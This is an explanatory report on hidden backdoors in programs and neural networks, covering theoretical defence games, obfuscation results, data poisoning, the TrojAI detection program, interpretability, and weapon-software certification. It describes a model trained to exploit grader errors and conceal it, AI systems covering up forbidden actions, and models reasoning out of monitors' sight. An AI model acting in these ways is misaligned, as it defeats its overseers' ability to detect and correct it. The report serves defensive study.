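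The trigger x* must be drawn at random after the attacker has fixed f. If the attacker chose the trigger, they could pick two equally ordinary functions that differ on one input and call either of them the original. If the trigger were drawn before f was fixed, the attacker could start with a function that already treats x* as a special case and produce f* by removing the special case. These rules favour the defender, since a real saboteur can choose both the trigger and the program.

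### What unlimited computing time can achieve

For a defender with unlimited time, the outcome depends on the *VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension* d of the class. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For example, functions that output 1 when a number reaches some threshold have d = 1, because they can give either answer on one number but can never output 1 for the smaller of two numbers and 0 for the larger. If every function in a class has a program of at most k bits, d is at most k.

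Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best achievable confidence is the larger of one half and 1 − Θ(dε), where Θ hides a constant factor. Their proof bounds it between 1 − 15dε and 1 − (d − 1)ε/2. With d = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, the defender's best achievable win rate is between 98.5% and 99.95%. Once ε exceeds about 1/d, the defender can do no better than guess against some attackers.

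The defender wins by predicting what the function should output on the suspicious input. A known method predicts this from m − 1 random examples and errs with probability at most d/m. The examples come from the possibly altered function, so the defender keeps m near 1/(5ε) so that each sample is unlikely to include an altered input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and rejects if the vote disagrees with the function's actual output.

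The attacker's best reply uses a set of d inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible. The answers on the other inputs then give no information about the answer on x*, and flipping that answer produces another ordinary member of the class.

### When the defender has to be efficient

The prediction method takes exponential time, but an efficient learning algorithm can replace it if the class has one. A class is *efficiently PAC (probably approximately correct) learnable* if an efficient algorithm, given random labelled examples of any function in the class, almost always outputs a program that errs on only a small fraction of inputs. Every such class is efficiently defendable, provided ε is below a suitable inverse polynomial.

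A class of functions can be defendable without being learnable, at least when programs can consult a shared random function. Christiano and colleagues describe a class of functions that are too random to learn. Each function's description records one special-cased input, so a defender only has to compare the suspicious input with the recorded one. The plain interlock is just as easy to defend because its trigger is written out in the code.

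Decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree is a flowchart that reads one input bit at each step and branches on it until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose the trees read 128-bit messages and have at most 1,000 leaves, all messages are equally likely, and the attacker may change fewer than one answer in ten billion. The defender runs the tree on the suspicious message, counts how many different bits the tree reads, and rejects the message if the count is 17 or more.

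An honest pair rarely fails this test. A leaf at depth 17 receives one message in 131,072, so 1,000 leaves at that depth or deeper together receive less than 0.8% of messages.

A backdoored pair almost always fails it. The original tree probably reads at most 16 bits of x*. If the altered tree also read at most 16, the two together would read at most 32, and every message that matches x* on those bits would reach the same two leaves and get two different answers. Those messages would make up at least one in 4.3 billion of all messages, more than the attacker may change.

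This defence takes no longer than running the tree once and needs no examples, so it is faster than any learning algorithm could be. Christiano and colleagues call it *mechanistic* because it uses how the function reached its answer. It relies on all messages being equally likely. If only one pair of consents is valid, a tree for the clean interlock must read all 128 bits before it answers "release", so the defence would reject the genuine consents too.

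The idea is hard to extend beyond trees. In formulas built from AND and OR, a defender can fail by looking for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read found a formula that differs from a simple original on only one input, although each of its gates receives every combination at least one eighth of the time. The defender would have to rewrite the formula before anything looked unusual.

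### Obfuscation defeats the efficient defender

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing against polynomial-size circuits. The attacker's original function is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, and the altered one returns the opposite output on x*.

The proof is the punctured-key argument described earlier. The attacker punctures the key at x* and flips the stored answer for x*, and no efficient defender can detect either step.

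This result is stronger in one respect than the hidden-trigger argument for the interlock, since the defender has the trigger and still cannot recognise it. That is possible only because nobody, including the bank, can independently work out the right loan decision. With the interlock, someone who knows which consents are valid can recognise the trigger as soon as it arrives, however well the author obfuscated the code.

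Much is unknown about the classes between trees and general circuits. Christiano and colleagues ask whether circuits of logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable. Under a standard assumption about computing discrete cube roots, such circuits are not efficiently learnable, so a defence would have to work without learning them.

They studied the game as an analogy for an AI model that cooperates in training and misbehaves when it recognises that training is over. The analogy is imperfect, because nothing ensures that such a model's triggers are random. They also point out that a defender given the original, unpunctured key could easily find the trigger in their obfuscated example. Information about how someone made a program can therefore help a defender more than the program's text.

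### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) drop the requirement that the defender detect anything. They compare this to handwashing, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from work on self-correcting programs in the 1980s and 1990. Suppose the right answer for any 128-bit message is whether it has an odd or even number of 1s in some fixed but unknown set of positions. A model answers correctly on 99% of messages, and a saboteur controls its answers on the other 1%. To get the answer for a message x, the defender picks a random message u and makes a second message v by flipping the bits of x wherever u has a 1. If the model is right about both u and v, the answer for x is "odd" exactly when the model's two answers differ.

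Taken separately, u and v are each equally likely to be any message, so each has a 1% chance of being one the saboteur controls. The model almost never has to answer x itself, and the combined answer is right at least 98% of the time even if x is a trigger. A majority vote over many choices of u makes the chance of error negligible.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define success by comparison with a clean model that depends only on the task. Whatever model the supplier delivers, the defender's output must be almost the same as the clean model's. The delivered model has to be accurate on average, which the defender can test. The correct answers must also have a suitable structure, which the defender generally has to assume. Three kinds of structure are enough when inputs are uniformly distributed:

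- *Linear functions of n numbers.* The defender picks two random points on a line through the input, reads off the model's answers there, and extends the straight line to the input. The median over many tries gives the result. This needs no labelled data, while learning the function from scratch needs at least about n examples.
- *Polynomials of degree d.* The same method works with d + 1 points on the line.
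- *Functions of n bits with no small Fourier coefficients.* Every function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities like the one above, and here each weight must be zero or reasonably large. The defender queries the model to find out which parities matter, then estimates their weights from fresh data. The result is an entire clean model.

The main drawback is lost accuracy. In the basic linear method, errors can grow by a factor of 20n, where n is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, a model accurate to within one dollar yields answers accurate to within 2,000 dollars, and the attacker can still steer the answer inside that margin. An improved version, which assumes that the noise in the true data is not malicious, removes any systematic bias.

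The Fourier method covers decision trees of depth log n, which nobody knows how to learn from random examples in polynomial time. But with n = 100, the guarantee holds only if the model is wrong on at most about one input in 360,000.

None of this contradicts the theorems on undetectability, because they apply to someone who has the model but no trigger, and the defender here never has to decide whether the model has a backdoor. The method also differs from *randomized smoothing*, a common defence that averages a model's answers over inputs near the given one. A saboteur can corrupt the model's answers throughout that neighbourhood without noticeably reducing overall accuracy, but not across most of the input space.

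The assumption about structure is unavoidable because, if the correct answers follow no pattern, the model's answers on other inputs give no information about the input in question. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show that no black-box method of this kind can beat ordinary learning for every distribution of inputs. They call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real systems, but it is far from obvious that recognising images or writing text has the structure it needs.

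### Controlling the random choices in training

Some backdoors depend on the trainer controlling the random numbers. In their statistical construction of July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues change only how the trainer generates the first layer. The training data and weight updates are the same as in honest training.

The cosine backdoor of 2022 likewise depends only on the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore warned that a proof of correct training is not enough unless the client also certifies that the randomness is genuine.

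A possible remedy is for the company to commit to its design before a public source that neither side controls produces a short random seed. A public pseudorandom generator then expands the seed into the first layer. Training never changes that layer, so the client can regenerate it and compare it with the delivered weights without repeating any training. For a layer with a million inputs and 1,000 outputs, that means comparing a billion numbers.

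The resulting layer would still map some lists of +1s and −1s almost to zero, as honestly generated layers do, but the company would not know any of these lists. Trying many seeds should not help, because each seed gives another matrix for which such lists are just as hard to find.

Researchers have proposed similar rules for training in general. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) computes the seed from the training data and uses that seed to set the starting weights and the order of the examples. It warns against relying on statistical tests of the starting weights, because an attacker could pass them with random-looking weights close to the ones they want. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) takes its seeds from the latest block of a blockchain, so nobody can prepare a model in advance and pass it off as the result of the required training.

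If training adjusts every weight, the client has to check the training as well as the seed. Repeating the training exactly is difficult because different hardware can round numbers differently. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) tries to solve this problem. Earlier schemes accepted small discrepancies, and attackers could exploit that tolerance.

### Backdoors that arrive through the data

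An attacker who cannot change the training algorithm or its random choices may still be able to tamper with the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on attackers who can influence training only through the labels of examples. If training on those examples produces a model that recognises triggers, the training procedure is an efficient method for learning what counts as a trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure to get a trigger detector.

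An attacker therefore cannot use labels to install a trigger condition that is infeasible to learn, such as a valid digital signature. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger conditions that each depended on a secret key. When the key was one secret position in the input, both the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded. When learning the condition meant solving a hard problem related to learning with errors, both stayed at chance.

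The defender needs examples of triggered inputs, and the full weights do not provide them. The theorem also does not cover attackers who optimise the content of the training examples, tamper with the randomness or edit the weights directly. It is most useful when combined with controls on how the developer trains the model, which can prevent some of those other attacks.

### Proofs that the builder supplies

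A defender can also require the builder to prove that a program is safe. In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee proposed *proof-carrying code*, in which the operator of a computer that accepts programs from strangers publishes a safety policy, and each program comes with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The operator only has to run a proof checker. As with the clean interlock, the builder knows why the program is safe and can write down the reason, even if a reader could not feasibly discover it from the finished code.

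This works for obfuscated programs too. An honest author can confidentially show an inspector the readable source code and the obfuscator's random choices, or avoid that disclosure with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. If one-way functions exist, every true statement with efficiently checkable evidence has such a proof. In *verifiable obfuscation*, the author proves that some source program meets the public specification and that the obfuscator turns it into exactly the delivered text. The evidence is the source program, a formal proof that it meets the specification, and the random choices.

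The author of the live-branch interlock cannot prove such a statement, because no source program that meets the specification computes the same function. An inspector who requires proofs can therefore accept obfuscated programs without the hidden-trigger argument applying. The argument still holds for the program texts, but only the honest author can supply the proof. For now this is possible only in principle, because provable iO would take too much computation to run.

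For neural networks, researchers have built zero-knowledge proofs of two more limited statements. A proof of inference shows that a particular output came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights, which stops a company from having one model evaluated and then deploying another. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* cites one such system from 2022. A proof of training shows that the weights resulted from a stated procedure and dataset. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on verifying training, cites several of these systems, including two from 2023 and 2024.

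Neither kind of proof shows that a network has no hidden functionality. A proof of inference would be just as valid for a backdoored model, and a proof of training is reassuring only to the extent that the data and the source of randomness can be trusted.

Bogdanov and colleagues point out that a backdoor could also let its owner prove that they made the network. A trainer who knows the secret in the first layer could do this repeatedly with zero-knowledge proofs, which would not reveal the secret. The researchers consider such proofs inefficient for general statements but expect this one to be practical, since it involves running the network on only two inputs.

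Developers can prove only what they have evidence for. The developer of an ordinary trained network knows how training went, but usually cannot explain why the network would never misbehave on an untested input.

### Whether an explanation always exists

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit where Christiano and colleagues wrote their paper on the defence game, has asked whether such reasons exist. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal idea that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason.

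ARC's formal version is about *reversible* circuits, in which no gate ever maps two different inputs to the same output. Take a reversible circuit C with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. It has the no-zeros property if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* is that there is an efficient verifier V, which receives C and an advice string π, such that:

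- For every C with the no-zeros property, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If C behaved like a random rearrangement of its inputs, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. About 1,024 should do so, and the probability that none does is roughly e^−1024, or 10^−445. Some circuits, such as one that flips every bit, never produce such an output from these inputs, but they have a structure that explains why. The conjecture is that a short string can always convey such an explanation to a verifier.

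The Alignment Research Center rejected simpler versions. One was about circuits that output 1 on every input, but many natural kinds of random circuit do that anyway, and a verifier could succeed by testing a few inputs.

Any branch condition on n bits can be turned into a reversible circuit that leaves its last n bits unchanged if the condition holds and flips them all if it does not. This circuit has the no-zeros property exactly when the branch has no trigger. If V had to reject every circuit without the property, instead of 99% of random ones, every branch without a trigger would have a short proof that it has none. The conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

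Weakening the requirement makes the conjecture more plausible but much less useful against a saboteur. V only has to reject most random circuits, and a saboteur's circuit is not random. For example, one branch of the interlock compares a generator's output with a stored constant. The natural argument is that this branch never runs because the generator almost never produces a random constant, but that argument looks equally good when the author has secretly chosen a constant that the generator does produce. The conjecture also implies only that the advice exists, and finding it might be infeasible.

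Critics have questioned what counts as an outrageous coincidence, since some unlikely things happen by chance. Hilton, who co-wrote the paper on the defence game, replies that the standard should depend on how many bits it takes to specify the event. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 events, so if each has a 1% probability, about ten should occur by chance. He also says ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if the no-zeros property turned out to be common among random reversible circuits, though he thinks this is very unlikely.

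*Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* proves that a slightly weakened version of the conjecture, together with a plausible extra assumption, implies much stronger versions. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose a version for neural networks in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. They prove that very wide random networks give nearly independent outputs on different inputs exactly when the function each unit applies is nonlinear and averages zero on Gaussian inputs. Ordinary ReLU units do not meet this condition, but shifted ones do.

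A proof seems unlikely, because the Alignment Research Center (ARC) suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. If NP equalled coNP, the conjecture would hold, provided that random circuits rarely have the no-zeros property. An unconditional refutation would therefore prove NP ≠ coNP, and therefore P ≠ NP, which is still an open problem. A refutation that relied on a cryptographic assumption would not have to solve that problem. ARC has said that it might change its research direction if the conjecture proved false for a substantive reason.

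In 2025, according to its *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned to a more concrete goal, which is to find methods that predict a network's outputs better than running it on random inputs does. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the center credits this work with generating many concrete technical problems. The work is based on the *matching sampling principle*, which *Low probability estimation* describes as the idea that an algorithm using the network's internal structure can estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well. Random messages almost never hit the interlock's trigger, so a defender would need methods that do far better than sampling to find it.

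## How far researchers can read trained weights, 2019 to 2026

Most buyers of a trained model cannot control how the supplier trains it, and suppliers cannot yet prove that an ordinary network has no hidden functionality. But a buyer who has the weights can inspect them. Since 2019, researchers have tested such inspection on thousands of networks with planted backdoors, most of them small, and on a few large language models.

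### The TrojAI program

The largest test was TrojAI. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a research agency for the US intelligence community, announced it in February 2019 and started it in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the program's final report, describes the intended setting as procurement, in which an agency buys a model from an outside company and has to check it, often without seeing the training data.

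In TrojAI, research teams wrote detectors that took a model's full weights and predicted whether it contained a backdoor, which TrojAI called a "trojan". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the detectors on models the teams had never seen. In each round, the teams also received a training set of similar models, with and without backdoors, so they knew what kind of network to expect. In early image rounds, a coloured polygon could make a backdoored model mistake one type of traffic sign for another.

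The test teams built 19,264 models and planted backdoors in about half of them:

| Type of model | Rounds | Number of models |
|---|---|---|
| Text tasks, such as judging sentiment or answering questions | 2021–2023 | 6,882 |
| Image classification | 2020–2024 | 6,790 |
| Cybersecurity, such as recognising malicious PDF files | 2022–2024 | 2,568 |
| Agents trained by trial and error in simulated worlds | 2023–2024 | 1,912 |
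| Object detection in images | 2022–2023 | 918 |
| Large language models | 2024 | 194 |

The language models, which had up to 9 billion weights, made up only 1% of the collection. One language model round had 12 models for training detectors and 12 for testing them.

Backdoor detectors did fairly well on small image classifiers. In the first full round of TrojAI, in 2020, teams had 1,000 models to study, and NIST held back 100 more for a final check. According to NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), several teams met the program's target on those 100 models, and two of them scored about 0.895. The score appears to be ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5.

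NIST warned that its leaderboard scores measured a detector's performance only on the dataset tested, not in general. Later rounds supported this warning. Reese and colleagues report that a technique that worked on one type of model, such as image classifiers, often failed on another, such as language models, and that teams had to do significant work to adapt it.

The even split between clean and backdoored models also makes the scores look more useful than they would be in practice. Suppose one in 1,000 delivered models has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of clean models. Out of 100,000 models, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 9,990, so more than 99% of its alarms would be false.

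### How the detectors searched

*Weight analysis*, one of the two main detection methods, looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when researchers had clean and backdoored examples to compare. In large models, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to stand out.

*Trigger inversion* starts with a wrong answer and searches for a change to the input that would cause it. With an image classifier, a detector can calculate how each pixel affects the answer and use this to improve a candidate trigger step by step. If adding a small patch makes the model label almost any picture a "stop sign", the model may have a backdoor. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the program's most successful approach, especially as the models grew, but it takes far more computation.

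Text is harder to search for triggers because a detector cannot change a word by a tiny amount and see whether the result improves. A vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10^50 possible triggers of ten fragments. A trigger can also be an abstract concept or depend on how a conversation develops, with no fixed wording to recover. Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's largest language models.

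False positives were a major problem throughout. A network that keeps misclassifying one kind of input may have a backdoor, or its developer may have trained it badly. Almost any image classifier also has adversarial examples, which a detector can mistake for triggers. The test teams tried to reduce both problems by training accurate, robust models and excluding any that missed their accuracy standard, but research teams still had to build filters to remove false alarms. Outside these tests, an inspector has to examine badly trained models too.

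Some false alarms pointed to real weaknesses. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural trojans", because an attacker could exploit them much like a planted trigger. Finding one shows that the model has a defect, but not that anyone sabotaged it.

From 2022, TrojAI also studied how to remove backdoors. The methods reduced the threat, but they generally made the models somewhat less accurate and could leave part of the backdoor in place. Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as unsolved. They also describe other researchers' experiments in which standard safety training failed to remove planted behaviour from language models and sometimes made the models better at recognising their triggers.

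### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

Investigators auditing a model have to work out what is wrong with it, whereas a TrojAI detector only had to predict whether a model had a backdoor. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit errors in the automated graders used in its training, and to conceal that it was doing so. They gave the model to four teams without telling them its hidden objective. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found it, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

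Because the exercise involved only one model and four teams, it provides little evidence about how often audits succeed. The successful teams could also search the training data for clues, so their success does not show that the weights alone would have been enough.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) returned to the same model with a tool that describes its *activations* in English. Activations are the numbers a network's units produce while processing a particular input. One copy of a language model receives the activations from one layer and writes a description of them. Another copy receives only that description and tries to reconstruct the original numbers. The researchers train the pair to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, so the description has to carry information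 about the activations. After training, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then had AI agents investigate the model with the hidden objective. Agents with the new tool were better at finding the root cause than agents without it, and they could succeed without the training data. This was a more demanding test of inspection than the 2025 exercise, although the researchers still knew there was something to find.

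The descriptions can be wrong. For a text about a royal dynasty, for example, the tool might name a king the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat the descriptions as leads and check them by other means.

The researchers also used the tool on a defect that nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly referred to the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training examples. Someone had translated the questions in these examples into English but left the answers in Russian.

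With this method, an auditor can describe activations only on the inputs they try. A hidden objective that affects many ordinary conversations leaves traces in many of them, but a backdoor with a rare trigger might leave almost none until someone supplies the trigger. If a network implemented the interlock program, an auditor could accurately describe its activity on a thousand ordinary messages and find no sign of the extra branch.

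### Comparing a model with an earlier version

An auditor who has a copy of the model from before the suspected tampering can look for what changed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) took language models that had received extra training to give them backdoors or other unwanted behaviour, and compared each *neuron* with the same neuron in the original model. Neurons are units in certain layers of the model, and each adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's running state, scaled by how strongly the neuron is active. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour from the weights.

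Having the original model helps an auditor greatly, because most of the network is nearly the same in both versions and can be ignored. TrojAI's test teams noticed a similar effect when they planted backdoors in existing models. The weights changed very little, which made detection easier in some ways than when they trained each model from scratch. But a buyer may have no clean original, and none exists if the supplier built in the backdoor from the start.

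Shone and Dunlap also examined models whose developers had tried to make them forget dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, sometimes through a mechanism resembling a backdoor. Developers who are trying to make a model safer can therefore unintentionally leave hidden functionality in its weights.

### Why weights are harder to read than code

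Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explains that researchers understand each neuron's arithmetic exactly but not why all that arithmetic produces the behaviour they see, which makes it hard to certify that a model is safe.

A reviewer of readable source code can compare what a line does with what its programmer meant it to do. No specification states what a trained weight is for, so an inspector has to infer its purpose from its effects and has nothing to check that inference against.

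A model's knowledge of a fact also tends to be spread over many neurons, whereas a conventional program often stores a fact, such as a price or a password, in one place. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), switching off a single neuron was rarely enough to make a model get a fact wrong, and causing an error usually required changing many. The neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so an inspector may still be able to read this knowledge.

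### Do neurons mix unrelated concepts?

Researchers disagree about whether a neuron has a purpose that a person could state. For several years, the standard view was that most do not. Anthropic (2023) described many neurons as *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example was a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*. A network that needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons would store each concept as a combination of neurons, so each neuron would take part in many unrelated combinations.

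If this is right, an inspector who studies neurons one by one will learn little. Many researchers therefore trained a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to re-express the neurons' activity as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. But the inspector is then reading an approximation of the model, which could leave out a rare backdoor.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers, including himself, had misread the evidence for superposition. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that he now thinks the famous cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape common to both. He thinks most neurons that seem to mix concepts started with one idea and expanded from it. For example, a neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself",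 which does not contain "iy".

Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, as two "poles". In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, he estimated that about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an earlier model. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, but cautions that the percentage depends on how much weak activity is included and what counts as a single job.

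Other results support parts of this argument. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found that neurons were as sparse a basis for tracing a model's computations as the features of sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in their study was active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one of the Gospels, and added the name "John" in both cases. An existing automated description of the neuron did not mention John because it covered only the inputs that activated the neuron.

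*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested whether written descriptions of neurons could predict when they fire. Given a description, an AI judge predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, when the alternative was random text. Tigges and colleagues also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied on each run raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They acknowledge that some neurons do mix concepts.

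That experiment used a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group writing as inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number of them for each word fragment. In the Gemma 3 family, that number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. The group also found that Tigges and colleagues had left out a block of neurons that is always switched on. Including it raised the share of neurons kept in their model from about 8% to 18%.

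In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the running state that passes between a model's layers but not in the neurons, where she thinks it would cause too much interference. *Media Monitor* also reports two sceptical responses to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and Hilton estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

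Hilton's and Cammarata's figures do not necessarily conflict, since someone could know the main job of most neurons without knowing how millions of them combine to produce an answer. Hidden functionality could depend on such a combination, or it could be in the part nobody understands. By inneratom-ai's figures, the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, or 2.7 million poles. If 2% to 4% of the poles were unexplained, as in Qwen3-32B, roughly 50,000 to 110,000 would remain. The extra branch of the plain interlock needs at most 256 simple units. A backdoor that came from training would probably involve more neurons than that, but a high average readability score cannot rule one out.

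### What has proved tractable

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. His team had long aimed to break models into understandable components and describe how they produce behaviour, but it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 18 months.

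Lindsey says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such tools to help monitor its models in operation, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

The change also reflects a growing need. Developers often look for misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but Lindsey reports that newer models can do more without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team also has to investigate real incidents, including some in which AI systems launched cyberattacks on real targets or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

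### Accidents, crude backdoors and informed saboteurs

The evidence that inspection works is strongest for behaviour that arose in training without anyone intending it. Researchers traced the Russian answers, a real defect in a commercial model, to their cause. But they knew what to explain because the model had already shown the behaviour, whereas an inspector looking for a dormant trigger has no observed behaviour to start from.

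TrojAI and the language model audits mostly cover behaviour that researchers planted by known methods and did not adapt to the particular detection tools. Inspectors often succeed in these tests, but they usually know that something may be there, and they often also have training data, similar models or a clean original.

Very little of this evidence covers a saboteur who knows the detection tools and can test a model with every published detector before delivering it. Mazeika and colleagues (2023) describe a competition with a track for making backdoors hard to detect, and the organisers used the winning method in the final round. That is closer to the real problem, but a public contest cannot show what a well-funded organisation could do with years of preparation. The theorems on undetectable backdoors do not answer that question either, because they do not cover ordinary trained networks.

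### Whether steady progress will be enough

Optimists can point to how quickly the tools have improved. In 2023, researchers understood few of the neurons in a language model, and by late 2026 AI agents could write descriptions that predict when a neuron will fire. The agents can also do much of the labour, which matters when a model has millions of neurons. The buyer can keep the weights and inspect them again with every new tool, so a saboteur has to defeat future methods as well as current ones.

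This argument is reasonable for accidental defects, which do not adapt to the tools that find them, but it is weaker against a capable adversary. Success on a test model shows that a method can find the kind of backdoor the model's builders thought of, and TrojAI's detectors often failed when the type of model changed, even when no one was trying to evade them. Researchers also publish their detectors, whereas the Air Force's reviewers must keep their methods from the developer. Inspecting a model later is little help if the backdoor has already done its damage.

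A more informative exercise would give one team full knowledge of the detection tools and ample time to plant backdoors. The auditors would receive a large set of mostly clean models, with no earlier versions or training data, and would not know how many had backdoors. Their score would penalize both false alarms and misses. None of the exercises described here combines these conditions, so they provide no estimate of how often an auditor would catch a saboteur who had prepared for the inspection.

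## A trained network measured against the rules for weapon code

An authority that certifies software must accept or refuse each program, even if it doesn't know how often its inspectors would catch a saboteur. The Air Force's rules for nuclear weapon software detail what such an authority can require. A large language model would fail these rules because of its size alone, so a small, unusually well-studied network is a more useful test case.

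### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Katz, Barrett and colleagues explain in *Reluplex* (2017) that the system's developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which may be too large for certified aircraft computers. The developers then trained 45 small networks, which take up less than 3 MB in total, to approximate the table.

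Each network takes five numbers as input: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. The system chooses which network to run from the previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height (nine settings). The network outputs a score for each of five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn and strong right turn. The system then gives the advice with the lowest score.

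*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) gives the layout as six hidden layers of 50 units each. All 300 are ReLU units. Each network has 13,305 stored numbers, including the constant added to each sum, and the 45 networks together have about 600,000.

These networks are unrelated to nuclear weapons, but suppose a weapon system used one of the same size to determine from five sensor measurements whether the conditions for a Critical Signal were met. The strictest rules would apply, because a component that validates a Critical Signal needs a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis.

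### Applying the rules one by one

In its software manual, DAFMAN 91-119, the Department of the Air Force counts "external parameters" and data files as software if they affect what the weapon system does (2.1.1.1). Weights appear to fit this description, since changing them changes the system's behaviour. The manual does not mention neural networks, so this is an interpretation. A developer could also write the weights into a C program as constants, which would make them source code in the ordinary sense.

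The table applies the main rules to a network with frozen weights that runs on a single processor.

| Requirement | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software cannot modify its own instructions (8.4) | Satisfied | The weights never change after training |
| The system verifies software when loading it (8.5.1) | Satisfied | The system can check a weight file like any other file |
| The memory layout is the same on every run (9.2.5) | Satisfied | The network has a fixed size |
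| Software that cancels signals or issues Safing Commands runs deterministically (8.16.2) | Satisfied | The processor does the same arithmetic in the same order every time |
| Developers use Ada, C or C++ (9.2.2) | Satisfied by the code that runs the network, without meaning for the weights | Nobody wrote the weights in a programming language |
| Source code is intelligible (4.4.3.1) | Unsatisfied | A reader cannot tell what a given weight is for |
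| Developers trace requirements to the lowest unit of software (8.2.1.1) | Unsatisfied | The trace stops at the network as a whole |
| Developers divide the software by function (8.2.7) | Unsatisfied | Layers divide the calculation into steps, not functions |
| The lowest-level signal components have a single purpose (8.2.8) | Unsatisfied, unless the whole network counts as one component | Training does not assign a purpose to any unit |
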